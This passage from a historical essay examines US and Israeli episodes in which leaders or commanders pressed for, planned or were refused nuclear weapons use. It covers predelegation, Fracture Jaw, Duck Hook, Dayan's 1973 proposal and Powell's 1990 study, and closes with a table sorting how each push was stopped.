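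The rule for troops abroad carried the most risk. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) explains that the instructions covered only major assaults, not border skirmishes, but mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If the Soviet Union and its allies had suddenly overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in a large European war, and he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves.

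Eisenhower spent much of 1958 and 1959 tightening the wording of the instructions. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that no one else had seen them. Dulles expected the instructions to leak anyway, and feared that allied governments would then restrict nuclear use or even try to expel American forces. In November 1959 Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. The orders to the Atlantic commander, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required proof that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened. They also required that bomber crews be warned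 they might be recalled on the way to their targets.

The political scientist Peter Roman has asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up some of their control over nuclear weapons. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, Eisenhower kept any nuclear decision for himself. But that same year he was working on instructions for an attack in which he could not be consulted. He feared that the forces would be unable to respond if the president were killed, so he accepted some risk of unauthorized or mistaken use.

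### Kennedy, Johnson and the locks

Bundy warned Kennedy about these instructions in January 1961, but Kennedy did not change them. Bundy wrote that if Soviet forces made a major military move and the commander on the spot could not get through to the president, that officer could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" without further orders.

In June 1962 Kennedy did order locks for land-based nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, were coded switches that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered the right code. Many of the weapons were at bases where allied troops would have fired them, and only a few American guards kept those troops from taking them. With a lock fitted, a thief, an allied crew or an American officer acting alone could not set off a weapon even if they had it in their possession.

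A lock does not stop someone who has the code, even if the order they are following is a mistake. Predelegation was meant for the hours when Washington could not send an order, so commanders could have used that permission on locked weapons only if the codes were also held outside Washington. The navy's submarine missiles had no locks throughout the Cold War. Locks also do not affect planning, since a staff can choose targets and assign aircraft without unlocking anything.

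McNamara came to think that predelegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. The air force had test-fired a long-range missile during the Cuban crisis, which may have influenced him. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. Johnson did so, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

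By then the orders had a code name, Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reproduces an aide's notes of the briefing that the Joint Chiefs gave Johnson on 4 March. If commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would decide, and if there was no vice president, Defense Secretary McNamara would. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. The people in the room had apparently chosen McNamara among themselves.

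The public knew nothing about this. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, had proposed letting field commanders decide on nuclear use in some circumstances. Johnson attacked Goldwater's views on nuclear weapons and said in a Labor Day speech that no president could give up responsibility for such a decision. He also denied that any advance authority existed. On 22 September Bundy advised him to say something about predelegation in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

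### The studies of 1966 and 1967

American war plans for Asia also assumed that a president would approve nuclear use. Admiral Harry Felt, who headed Pacific Command until 1964, believed American troops could not hold off communist armies in a major ground war without tactical nuclear weapons. Tannenwald reports that Felt thought commanders had to be free to use them, as the contingency plans assumed. Later plans for a Chinese intervention in Vietnam included nuclear strikes on targets in China, if the Joint Chiefs directed them. The United States kept no nuclear weapons in Vietnam itself, but it had some on aircraft carriers and in stockpiles around the region, and their number grew until mid-1967.

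In February 1966 the director of the CIA asked the agency's staff to think ahead to the use of nuclear weapons in the war. A note published by the National Security Archive describes the scenario he had in mind, in which Chinese troops have entered the fighting in large numbers, the Americans are losing, and the United States uses low-yield weapons on the battlefield.

The CIA's *Use of Nuclear Weapons in the Vietnam War* (March 1966) predicted that nuclear use would be one of the most important events of modern history. There would be widespread revulsion that the United States had broken a "20-year taboo", almost regardless of the circumstances and the choice of targets, though these would affect the world's reaction to some extent. It also predicted intense agitation in Japan, which would probably restrict American use of Japanese bases, so the United States risked losing some of the bases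 that supported the war.

The physicist Freeman Dyson and three other scientists examined the military side in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a 55-page Pentagon-funded study that they worked on in 1966 and issued in March 1967. They belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense. According to the study, most experts and the public already believed that nuclear weapons would offer "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost". The scientists thought this belief usually rested on intuition, and they set out to test it by looking at possible targets and at how the enemy might retaliate. Kucia, in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, reports the quoted words as the scientists' conclusion rather than the belief they were testing.

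Retaliation turned out to be a serious problem. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* summarizes a calculation that destroying the about 70 targets at the 14 main American bases in Vietnam would take around 150 weapons of 10 kilotons each, allowing for duds and losses. China did not have that many in 1966, but the Soviet Union did and could have supplied them. Saigon's airport was the most attractive single target, and its guards could not have kept out a bomb in a suitcase. American forces had more to lose if both sides used nuclear weapons, because they had large, fixed bases and the Viet Minh's successors did not. NSC planners had made a similar point about the Korean ports in 1953.

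Tannenwald concludes that the study argued strongly against nuclear use. Together, the two papers made a good case that the political damage would far outweigh any military gain, but neither stopped the officers in the Pacific from planning for nuclear use.

### Fracture Jaw, day by day

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops were gathering around Khe Sanh, a remote marine base in the far northwest of South Vietnam. Johnson worried that the base would become his Dien Bien Phu. At the end of the month about 84,000 communist fighters attacked more than 100 cities and towns across the South in the Tet Offensive. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) reconstructs what happened next from declassified cables and memoranda.

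On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, wrote to General Earle Wheeler, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Ginsburgh said someone would raise the question of tactical nuclear weapons if the situation at Khe Sanh became desperate. He suggested a private channel to General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, and asked that any plans be "very very very closely held".

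Wheeler cabled Westmoreland and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the head of Pacific Command, on 1 February. He thought such a crisis unlikely but asked whether there were suitable targets, whether they should do some planning, and what the main arguments were for and against nuclear use. Sharp answered the same day that planning was already "well underway". A special group was working in Okinawa under the code name Fracture Jaw. Sharp considered nuclear use a "very remote" possibility but thought prudence required detailed work on warheads and delivery.

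Wheeler also testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee behind closed doors that day. Later that month, Time's *The Nuclear Rumble* cited leaked reports that a senator had asked him about nuclear weapons. Wheeler reportedly replied that the Pentagon would recommend using them if the outcome at Khe Sanh depended on it, but that he believed the base could hold without them.

On 2 February Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, sent Johnson a memorandum about avoiding a battlefield crisis in which Westmoreland and the Chiefs would ask for tactical nuclear weapons. He advised Johnson to tell Wheeler privately that it was his duty to make such a request less likely. Rostow did not mention that anyone was planning for nuclear use, and he may not have known. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening. Wheeler then passed on a message from Westmoreland, who said he should not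 need nuclear weapons in the present situation. But if things changed dramatically near the border with North Vietnam, nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates for employment".

Johnson apparently wanted to know where this had come from. On 3 February Rostow explained that he had allowed Ginsburgh to raise the matter with Wheeler "informally", that it was not a White House request, and that he had not expected it to lead to formal staff work. "The fault, therefore, is mine," he wrote, though the query had not started the planning.

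The planners carried on, and on 7 February Sharp called the Okinawa group's plan "conceptually sound" and asked Westmoreland to send him a full version quickly so that other staffs could draw up supporting plans. Westmoreland approved it on 10 February. Within hours Wheeler told Sharp not to forward any Fracture Jaw plans until the Joint Chiefs asked for them or a critical situation arose. This kept the plan out of Washington but did not stop work on it. On 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to end all planning and to make sure nobody with access to the project revealed that it had existed.

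### How Johnson found out

If Johnson followed Rostow's advice, he made his general view clear to Wheeler on 2 February. But there is no record of exactly what he said, and Rostow had suggested only that he discourage a request for nuclear weapons. An officer could have obeyed that and still prepared a contingency plan. Sharp and Westmoreland took the plan through drafting, review and approval in the week after Johnson told Wheeler he did not want to face the question, but the evidence does not show that they defied an order to stop planning.

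Rumors brought the matter back to Johnson. On about 5 February an anonymous caller told the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to look into why the physicist Richard Garwin and other nuclear weapons experts had gone to Vietnam. On 9 February the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, wrote to Dean Rusk, still secretary of state, to ask about it. Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running against Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview broadcast that day that he knew of demands to use tactical nuclear weapons.

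The caller was wrong about the scientists. Johnson explained in a recorded telephone call, the Miller Center's *No Nuclear Weapons in South Vietnam*, that they had been working on a barrier of electronic sensors to detect enemy troops, and that Westmoreland also wanted to scatter small mines around Khe Sanh. But the mistaken tip led Johnson to ask about nuclear weapons just as Westmoreland was approving a real plan to use them.

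On the morning of 10 February, Rostow assured Johnson that there were no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam and that none could be sent there without his authority. That afternoon Johnson asked McNamara whether this was true, and McNamara said it was, according to the meeting notes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*. Johnson also asked whether to expect more trouble on "the nuclear matter", and his press secretary thought it would die down. Tom Johnson, the aide who took the notes, later remembered the president as "extraordinarily upset" when he learned that the planning had begun, and said the president sent forceful word to shut it down.

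The New York Times' *U.S. General Considered Nuclear Response in Vietnam War, Cables Show* (2018) gives a simpler account, based on documents that the historian Michael Beschloss found. It reports that Westmoreland activated a plan to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam, Rostow alerted Johnson, and Johnson overruled Westmoreland. Beschloss told the paper that Westmoreland was pressing Johnson to send the weapons.

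The cables fit the *Times* account poorly. Westmoreland dealt with Sharp and Wheeler, and he told them he should not need nuclear weapons unless the fighting got much worse. Rostow left the planning out of his first memorandum and apologized for the query in his second. In his third, on 10 February, he was answering Johnson's questions. Bowden, who had described the plan in a book the year before, also faults the *Times* account in *There's More to the Story of LBJ's Contemplation of Nuking Vietnam* (2018) for omitting the leak to the Senate committee. He thinks the horrified public response to McCarthy's charge almost certainly helped to kill the plan. In the *Times* account, the president's own staff warned him, which makes the system look more reliable than it was.

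Johnson told reporters on 16 February that, as far as he was aware, the Joint Chiefs had never considered or recommended using nuclear weapons. Milonopoulos defends this statement as carefully worded and accurate, which seems generous, since the chairman of the Chiefs had asked two commanders for targets and for the arguments on each side. Three days later, in the recorded call with Eisenhower, Johnson went further, saying that the Chiefs had "never made a study" and that nobody had recommended nuclear use in his four years as president. Eisenhower had himself advised Johnson in February 1965 to use tactical nuclear weapons from aircraft carriers if China entered the war.

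Milonopoulos notes that contingency planning is a normal part of the military's job, and that deterrence depends on it. Fracture Jaw was also several steps short of a strike, because Johnson would have had to approve moving the weapons and then using them. But every official who handled the plan had a reason to keep it from him. Rostow wanted to spare him a request, Wheeler did not want the plan in Washington, and Sharp wanted secrecy. As a result, a theatre commander approved the plan without anyone recommending it to the president or explaining to him why it was a bad idea.

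If the marines at Khe Sanh had been close to defeat, Johnson would probably have received the recommendation and the finished plan together, with very little time to question either. The CIA's warning about Japan and the scientists' figures on American bases would have been most useful earlier, while officers were still deciding whether to start planning.

### The Furtherance orders of 1968

The standing orders that Johnson had approved in 1964 were still in force on 14 October 1968, when his advisers asked him to change them. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained that the orders called for a full nuclear response if an enemy attacked the United States and the president was dead or missing. The response would hit both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible, even if the attack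 was small or accidental. The orders also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

Clifford proposed that the response be directed at one country or the other, that it could be limited, and that commanders answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. He also proposed replacing the single document with two, the second a guide to American nuclear agreements with other governments. Rostow said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Wheeler said he had consulted all the Joint Chiefs and the commanders, and that the Chiefs recommended approval. The heads of the air force, navy and marines each agreed. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

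Burr writes that the old policy called for a full-scale nuclear counterattack even if the first strike was conventional. This is somewhat uncertain, because the notes do not include the size of the nuclear response to a conventional attack, and the instructions Bundy summarized in 1964 barred commanders from striking Soviet territory if only American forces overseas were under attack. Burr is also unsure which war plan Clifford meant. Even if the policy called for a smaller nuclear response, a commander who had lost contact with Washington could have turned a conventional war into a nuclear one by following instructions.

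As early as 1960, David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, had objected to attacking China automatically, saying it was unfair to include China in the main nuclear war plan if it had done nothing. A later version of that plan allowed the president to spare individual countries. The emergency orders apparently contained no such option, so a commander acting in the president's place would have had less freedom than the president to spare China. Rostow and other officials at the NSC and the State and Defense Departments had exchanged papers on the Furtherance instructions from 1965 to 1967, and it is not clear why the correction took until the last months of Johnson's term.

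Secrecy probably contributed to the delay. Burr notes that even the people writing top secret studies of how the government would communicate in a nuclear war could not freely discuss predelegation, so few officials had the chance to notice that the orders were out of date. The State Department's official published record of the October meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, omits the three changes, which became public only in 2012.

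Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance file to Henry Kissinger, the next national security adviser. The available documents do not show whether Richard Nixon, who soon had his own nuclear plans for Vietnam, changed the orders again. Research by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicates that some form of predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s.

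## What happened when the push came from presidents and ministers?

Eisenhower showed more interest than his generals in using atomic weapons in Korea in 1953, and in later cases the idea also sometimes came from leaders rather than their advisers. Richard Nixon's White House studied nuclear strikes on North Vietnam in 1969, and Nixon talked of using a nuclear bomb there in 1972. The Israeli defense minister raised the subject in 1973, as did the American defense secretary in 1990. In each case someone close to them objected, and none of the proposals led to an order.

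### Duck Hook

Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting to end the Vietnam War quickly and on favorable terms. He had been Eisenhower's vice president and believed that a nuclear threat had ended the Korean War. Eisenhower told Lyndon Johnson the same story in 1965. *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) reports that Johnson's State Department looked into the story and found no document that supported it as specifically as Eisenhower told it. Nixon still based a strategy on it, now known as the madman theory, and tried to make adversaries fear that he would use extreme force.

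A week after Nixon's inauguration, someone at a Pentagon lunch, probably the president or his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, asked for military moves that might "jar" North Vietnam into concessions. The Joint Staff's list of suggestions included hinting at a "technical escalation" by sending experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the Far East. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, forwarded the list but told Kissinger that the disadvantages impressed him more than the chance of success.

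In July navy officers drew up a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine the port of Haiphong. That month Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" if the peace talks had produced nothing by 1 November. Kissinger's staff then added heavy bombing to the plan. Kissinger told a small planning group to design a "savage, decisive blow", and said he refused to believe that North Vietnam had no breaking point.

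A planning paper of 13 September included two nuclear options. One was a "clean" strike on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. "Clean" probably meant exploding a small weapon in the air to limit fallout. The other option was a strike on the two railroad lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper.

On 29 September two of Kissinger's aides, Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, asked for a rewrite of another planning paper. They wanted Nixon to decide in advance how far he would go, because he could not "confront the issue of using tactical nuclear weapons in the midst of the exercise". Deciding in advance would have avoided the danger Eisenhower ran near Taiwan in 1958, when he risked having to decide in the middle of a battle. But Nixon would also have had to commit himself to nuclear use before he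 knew whether he would need it, which NSC-30 had warned against.

The nuclear options had nearly disappeared by 2 October, when Kissinger's staff finished a long report for Nixon. Its outline of military operations did not include them. On nuclear weapons, an attached list of "Important Questions" included only whether the United States should be prepared to use them. Nixon may never have received the report, although Kissinger most likely briefed him.

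*Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) describes the participants' conflicting memories. In one secondhand account, Kissinger told his staff that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but did not rule out using one device to block a railroad pass to China. Morris said he had seen plans for nuclear airbursts on at least two sites. Charles Colson, a White House aide who was not in the group, claimed that Nixon's chief of staff had told him Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options. Lake remembered no nuclear planning. The documents do not settle whether Nixon or Kissinger asked for nuclear planning.

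### Why Nixon canceled it

Nixon called off Duck Hook between 2 and 6 October. Laird and William Rogers, the secretary of state, both opposed escalating the war. Nixon also doubted that he could keep public support for the three to six months the campaign might take. Protesters had planned huge demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, on either side of the planned attack. In late September he asked Kissinger whether they could strike before the first one, and Kissinger said they could but that it would look to Hanoi like a trick. North Vietnam had ignored Nixon's threats, and a lull in the fighting suggested that South Vietnam's army might be able to take over more of the war.

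Burr and Kimball think a severe written critique from Laird very likely influenced Nixon. Laird warned that the United States could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, that mining would disrupt North Vietnam's imports only temporarily, and that many civilians would die. But Laird dated the critique 8 October, which by Burr and Kimball's own reckoning was at least two days after the cancellation. The critique may have confirmed the decision, and Nixon already knew Laird's general view.

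Laird's memorandum also dealt with a different plan, a conventional one that the Joint Chiefs had ordered from officers in Saigon. He probably never saw the latest Duck Hook papers. Kissinger considered him an opponent on Vietnam and got military advice through Captain Rembrandt Robinson, a navy officer who worked for both the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council. Laird later said that he never saw the memorandum from Lake and Morris and that raising nuclear use was a "laughable thing". He also remembered that Kissinger always kept the nuclear threat as an option, and that he told Kissinger to "just forget it". Laird and Rogers therefore screened out the nuclear options mainly by opposing the campaign that contained them, much as the Chiefs had done over Indochina in 1954.

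### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon worried that Hanoi and Moscow would see the cancellation as weakness, so he ordered a worldwide alert, hoping it would make the Soviet Union press North Vietnam to compromise. It ran from 13 to 30 October under the name "JCS Readiness Test". Strategic Air Command stopped training flights to have more bombers ready, warships changed their movements, and the navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading for Haiphong. In the last four days, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska.

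Laird wanted to postpone the president's alert because it overlapped with High Heels, an annual exercise in which senior officials and commanders practiced the procedures for nuclear war. An intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might pick up a practice message ordering nuclear use while they were watching real American forces get ready. Kissinger refused to wait, so Laird reduced the danger by limiting High Heels to officials in the Washington area and leaving out commanders in the field.

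The White House did not tell the military what the alert was for. A week after it ended, General Wheeler, still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird that he could hardly judge its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. There is stronger evidence that the alert was about Vietnam than that it was about China. Kissinger asked the Pentagon to show that the United States was ready for anything "on or about 1 November", the date of Nixon's ultimatum, and the White House kept reports on Soviet reactions in its Vietnam files. Some think the real reason was intelligence reports, also discussed on the Federation's page, that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on China's nuclear facilities.

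The alert changed neither Moscow's policy nor Hanoi's position in the talks. Burr and Kimball found no sign in Soviet memoirs that leaders in Moscow had noticed it. China did put its forces on alert, in response to either American or Soviet actions.

### Was Nixon bluffing?

In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam launched a large offensive in the South. On 25 April, Nixon and Kissinger were discussing heavier bombing, including attacks on North Vietnam's river dikes. Nixon said, "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb." Kissinger answered, "That, I think, would just be too much." Nixon asked whether the idea bothered Kissinger and told him to "think big". The Independent's report on the release of the tape of this conversation, *Nixon wanted to drop nuclear bomb on Vietnam*, leaves open whether Nixon was serious or trying to provoke Kissinger.

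Nixon considered a nuclear strike because he assumed that one on some other target would kill fewer civilians than flooding North Vietnam, and would still shock Hanoi and Moscow. But Kissinger and other advisers had misgivings, which Nixon may have shared, and he settled for letting the enemy fear that he might use the bomb.

The 1969 alert was a bluff, because Nixon had already canceled the attack it was supposed to suggest. The 1972 conversation could not have been a bluff aimed at Hanoi, which had no way of hearing it. It was not an order either, and Nixon let Kissinger's objection stand. The September 1969 paper is harder to classify. It was not meant for the enemy to see, and it listed mountain passes to bomb, which a threat does not require. Somebody on the staff therefore took the option seriously, but that is weak evidence about what Nixon himself wanted.

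In August 1972 Kissinger told a Defense Department official that Nixon's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy. This supports the view that Nixon mostly meant to frighten people. But a president who only wants to look ready for nuclear war will give many of the same orders as one who is ready for it. The officers who carried out Nixon's orders in October 1969 did not know whether he was ready for it.

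Burr and Kimball suggest that Nixon and Kissinger may have considered nuclear use more seriously than earlier administrations had. This is doubtful for Eisenhower's administration, because the papers from Nixon's first year contain nothing comparable to the Korean plan of May 1953.

### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. That morning Moshe Dayan, the defense minister and a former chief of staff, had been so confident that he opposed calling up all the reserves. By the next afternoon Syrian forces were advancing on the Golan Heights, and Israel had lost its front line along the Suez Canal. Dayan came back from the front convinced that the country was fighting for its survival.

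The account of what happened next comes largely from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Yisrael Galili, the minister closest to Prime Minister Golda Meir. He told the story on video to the historian Cohen (2008), in *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu*. Azaryahu was waiting in the corridor outside Meir's office when Shalheveth Freier, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, arrived and sat down some distance away. Galili eventually came out and, over a meal, told Azaryahu what had happened inside.

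According to Azaryahu, the meeting was breaking up and the military chief of staff, David Elazar, had already left when Dayan said he had forgotten something important. He thought Israel should prepare to demonstrate a nuclear weapon because time was short. He had asked Freier to come so that Meir could authorize the preparations at once, which would save half a day if the government later decided to go ahead. Galili and Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, objected strongly, saying that the reserves were still on their way to the Golan and would soon change the balance there, and that nobody should panic. Meir told Dayan to forget it. Dayan accepted her decision but said he was not convinced.

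Galili was afraid Dayan might not pass the decision on. He went back and asked Meir's military secretary to call Freier in, so that Freier would hear the refusal from Meir herself.

Azaryahu did not attend the meeting. He was 91 when he gave the interview, 35 years after the war, and could not name the day or the hour. Cohen worked out the date and, in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2013), checked the story against the official minutes of the session held just before. Azaryahu remembered a discussion about sending a former chief of staff, Haim Bar-Lev, to the northern front, but that took place at another meeting. The minutes stop at 4:20 p.m., when most of the staff left the room, and do not mention nuclear weapons. Cohen thinks the ministers waited until nobody was taking notes. That is plausible, but if he is right, the minutes can neither confirm nor refute the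 story.

Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, points out that Cohen had earlier placed the meeting on 9 October. On that date Dayan would have been reacting to the failure of Israel's counterattack in the south, which had not yet begun on 7 October. Raz also found two further pieces of testimony. In one, a 1995 interview, Azaryahu told much the same story, saying that Dayan wanted to warn the Arabs by "threats or a test explosion or the like". This shows that he didn't invent the story in old age, but it doesn't come from a second witness. He complained in the interview that press leaks had left out the decisive part played by Galili and Allon, so he had a reason to exaggerate his old employer's role.

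Bar-Lev's account, published in 2013, is more independent. He wrote that Meir told him on Sunday (7 October) that Dayan wanted to retreat on both fronts and, if that failed, to use "non-conventional means". This supports the date and Dayan's state of mind, but Bar-Lev described the weapons as a last resort and did not mention a demonstration. Dayan probably raised the nuclear option that day and Meir probably refused, but only Azaryahu reported the door handle and the exact words.

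Researchers also disagree about whether the refusal settled the matter. William Quandt, who worked on the US National Security Council staff, has said that American intelligence saw Israel put its Jericho missiles on alert in the first days of the war. Cohen and four colleagues believed him and concluded that Israeli officials, possibly below the prime minister, had raised the readiness of the nuclear forces. Raz thinks Quandt confused the date. On 17 October the Americans found Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, and Elazar responded by ordering a Jericho battery into the open. Kissinger and his deputy remembered no earlier alert, and no document shows one. But if Quandt is right, some preparation went ahead without Meir's approval or against her wishes.

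Cohen concludes that Israel's leaders discovered their own commitment to the nuclear taboo that afternoon. Galili and Allon believed that Israel's weapons existed only to deter, while Dayan thought the country might use them in an extreme emergency. But Galili and Allon also argued that Israel could win without them, and nobody knows what they would have advised if the reserves had failed to hold the Golan.

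### Cheney's question and Powell's answer

In late 1990, as the United States prepared to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi units. According to *My American Journey*, a Time article about Powell's memoirs, Powell replied, "We're not going to let that genie loose." Cheney agreed but was curious about what such a strike would take. Powell was unnerved to learn that seriously damaging a single armored division spread out in the desert would require a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He showed Cheney the analysis and then had it destroyed.

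Cheney's request sounds less hypothetical in the journalist Peter Baker's account than in Powell's, where it seems more like idle curiosity. In a passage reposted by the website 911plus, Baker writes that Cheney was worried about "bugs and gas" and ordered contingency plans for nuclear use in case Iraq attacked with biological or chemical weapons. He writes that Powell destroyed the study because the idea was so sensitive. The two accounts are compatible, since Cheney could have wanted a plan for one contingency without expecting to need it.

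Powell did what Cheney asked, and the resulting paper was a stronger argument against nuclear use than a refusal would have been, because dispersed tanks, like the troops around Dien Bien Phu, made a poor atomic target. Destroying the paper kept anyone from leaking it or developing it into a full plan, as officers in the Pacific had done with Fracture Jaw in 1968. But it also meant that a later defense secretary with the same question could not consult it.

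### Schlesinger and the orders of August 1974

Cheney and Dayan both had a superior who could refuse them. In August 1974, some officials feared the president himself. Nixon was about to resign over Watergate, the cover-up of a burglary at the opposing party's headquarters. Two weeks after he left, newspapers reported that James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, had kept unusually close control of military orders. According to *Time*, an official told the *New York Times* that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly.

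*Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, reports that the source was Schlesinger himself, talking to reporters at a lunch. He later said he had instructed that any White House order that bypassed him "was to be sent to me directly and not to be acted upon". Gerald Ford, the new president, was furious and called it "inexcusable" to suggest that commanders might have joined in something illegal.

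History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that Schlesinger's story is false because no document supports it. The messages that went to commanders on 8 and 9 August asked for vigilance and pledged loyalty to Ford. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous". The article also says that no other official backed Schlesinger's version, which may be too strong. In a popular history magazine, Taylor writes that in July 1974 Schlesinger told General George Brown, then the chairman, to bring him every White House order at once, and that Brown later confirmed this. But in the words Taylor quotes, Brown explained only that the normal process would have caught an irregular order, because troop orders pass through a Pentagon command center.

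Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind to Brown. The evidence that he told commanders in the field is much weaker, and the evidence for the nuclear part of the story is weaker still, since the quoted versions concern orders in general or troop movements. According to the Office of the Historian, Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum on the day he took office that put into effect emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons. The procedures dated from Eisenhower's time, so Ford was apparently renewing the predelegation orders.

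The story still influenced later officers. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley told senior officers to consult him before carrying out any attack order, including a nuclear one, and asked each of them to agree aloud. The Japan Times (2021), citing a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger".

### What can subordinates lawfully do?

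The president and the defense secretary are the only civilians in the military chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021). For ordinary troop orders, Schlesinger could claim that he was upholding that chain, because an order from a White House aide to a military unit would have bypassed it. A nuclear order from the president is different because the president has sole authority to give it. It would be lawful to tell officers to inform the secretary of such an order, but telling them not to act until the secretary approved would create a veto that no law provides. The same distinction applies to Milley, who as chairman could ask officers to consult him but not order them to.

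Subordinates may argue, as Kissinger did in 1972, or produce an analysis showing how poor the option is, as Powell did. They may ask what an order means and whether it is authentic, and officers must refuse a clearly illegal one. They may also resign. Elliot Richardson, Schlesinger's predecessor at the Pentagon, was attorney general in October 1973 when Nixon ordered him to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, but another Justice Department official fired the prosecutor the same evening. During a nuclear crisis, a president could find someone else to carry out an order just as quickly.

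Israel seems to have had a stronger rule. Cohen believes the prime minister and the defense minister both had to approve nuclear preparations, although the procedures of 1973 remain secret. Such a rule stops either of them from acting alone, but it would not have stopped the preparations if Meir had agreed with Dayan. Galili and Allon apparently had no formal veto and relied on persuading Meir.

All these methods depend on knowing about the proposal in time. Kissinger kept the Duck Hook papers from Laird by working through a navy captain, and Dayan waited until Elazar had left the room before making his proposal.

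## What stopped these recommendations, and was it civilian control?

Between 1950 and 1990, leaders or their advisers pushed to use nuclear weapons, or prepared to use them, in at least thirteen episodes. In the table below, a stop is "designed" if it came from people whose job included judging the proposal, and "accidental" if it depended on an event or on someone who had no such job.

| Case | Who pressed | Who resisted | What stopped it | Kind of stop |
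|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, July 1950 to March 1951 | CIA director, Symington, MacArthur | Joint Chiefs, State Department, Britain | Truman or his advisers turned it down | Designed |
| Korea, April 1951 | Joint Chiefs | Bradley, who held back the order | No air attack from outside Korea | Accidental |
| Korea, 1953 | Eisenhower, later the Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs at first | Armistice | Accidental |
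| Indochina, 1954 | Army planners, NSC planning staff | Ridgway, army intelligence, Britain | Staff review; conditions on entering the war | Designed |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Eisenhower, Dulles, Joint Chiefs | Almost nobody | China did not invade | Accidental |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Joint Chiefs | Eisenhower, Gerard Smith | Order to start with conventional weapons; Chinese restraint | Both |
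| Laos, 1961 | McNamara, several service chiefs | Kennedy | Delay, then a cease-fire | Both |
| Berlin, 1961 | Acheson, Joint Chiefs, Norstad | Kennedy, some White House staff | Conventional steps first; Khrushchev dropped his deadline | Both |
| Cuba, 1962 | Castro | Khrushchev | Khrushchev refused; no American invasion | Both |
| Vietnam, 1968 | Pacific commanders | Johnson | A leak, then Johnson's order | Accidental |
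| Vietnam, 1969–72 | Nixon and his staff | Laird, Rogers; Kissinger in 1972 | Nixon canceled one campaign and dropped a later idea | Both |
| Israel, 1973 | Dayan | Meir, Galili, Allon | Meir refused | Designed |
| Persian Gulf, 1990 | Cheney | Powell | Staff study found it impractical | Designed |

Only the 1958 and 1968 episodes fit the usual account well, in which officers press to use nuclear weapons and civilians hold them back. Officers also pressed on their own in April 1951, but the civilian president agreed. In the other ten episodes, political leaders or civilian officials did some or all of the pushing. Officers did much of the resisting in five, from the Joint Chiefs in 1950 to Powell forty years later.

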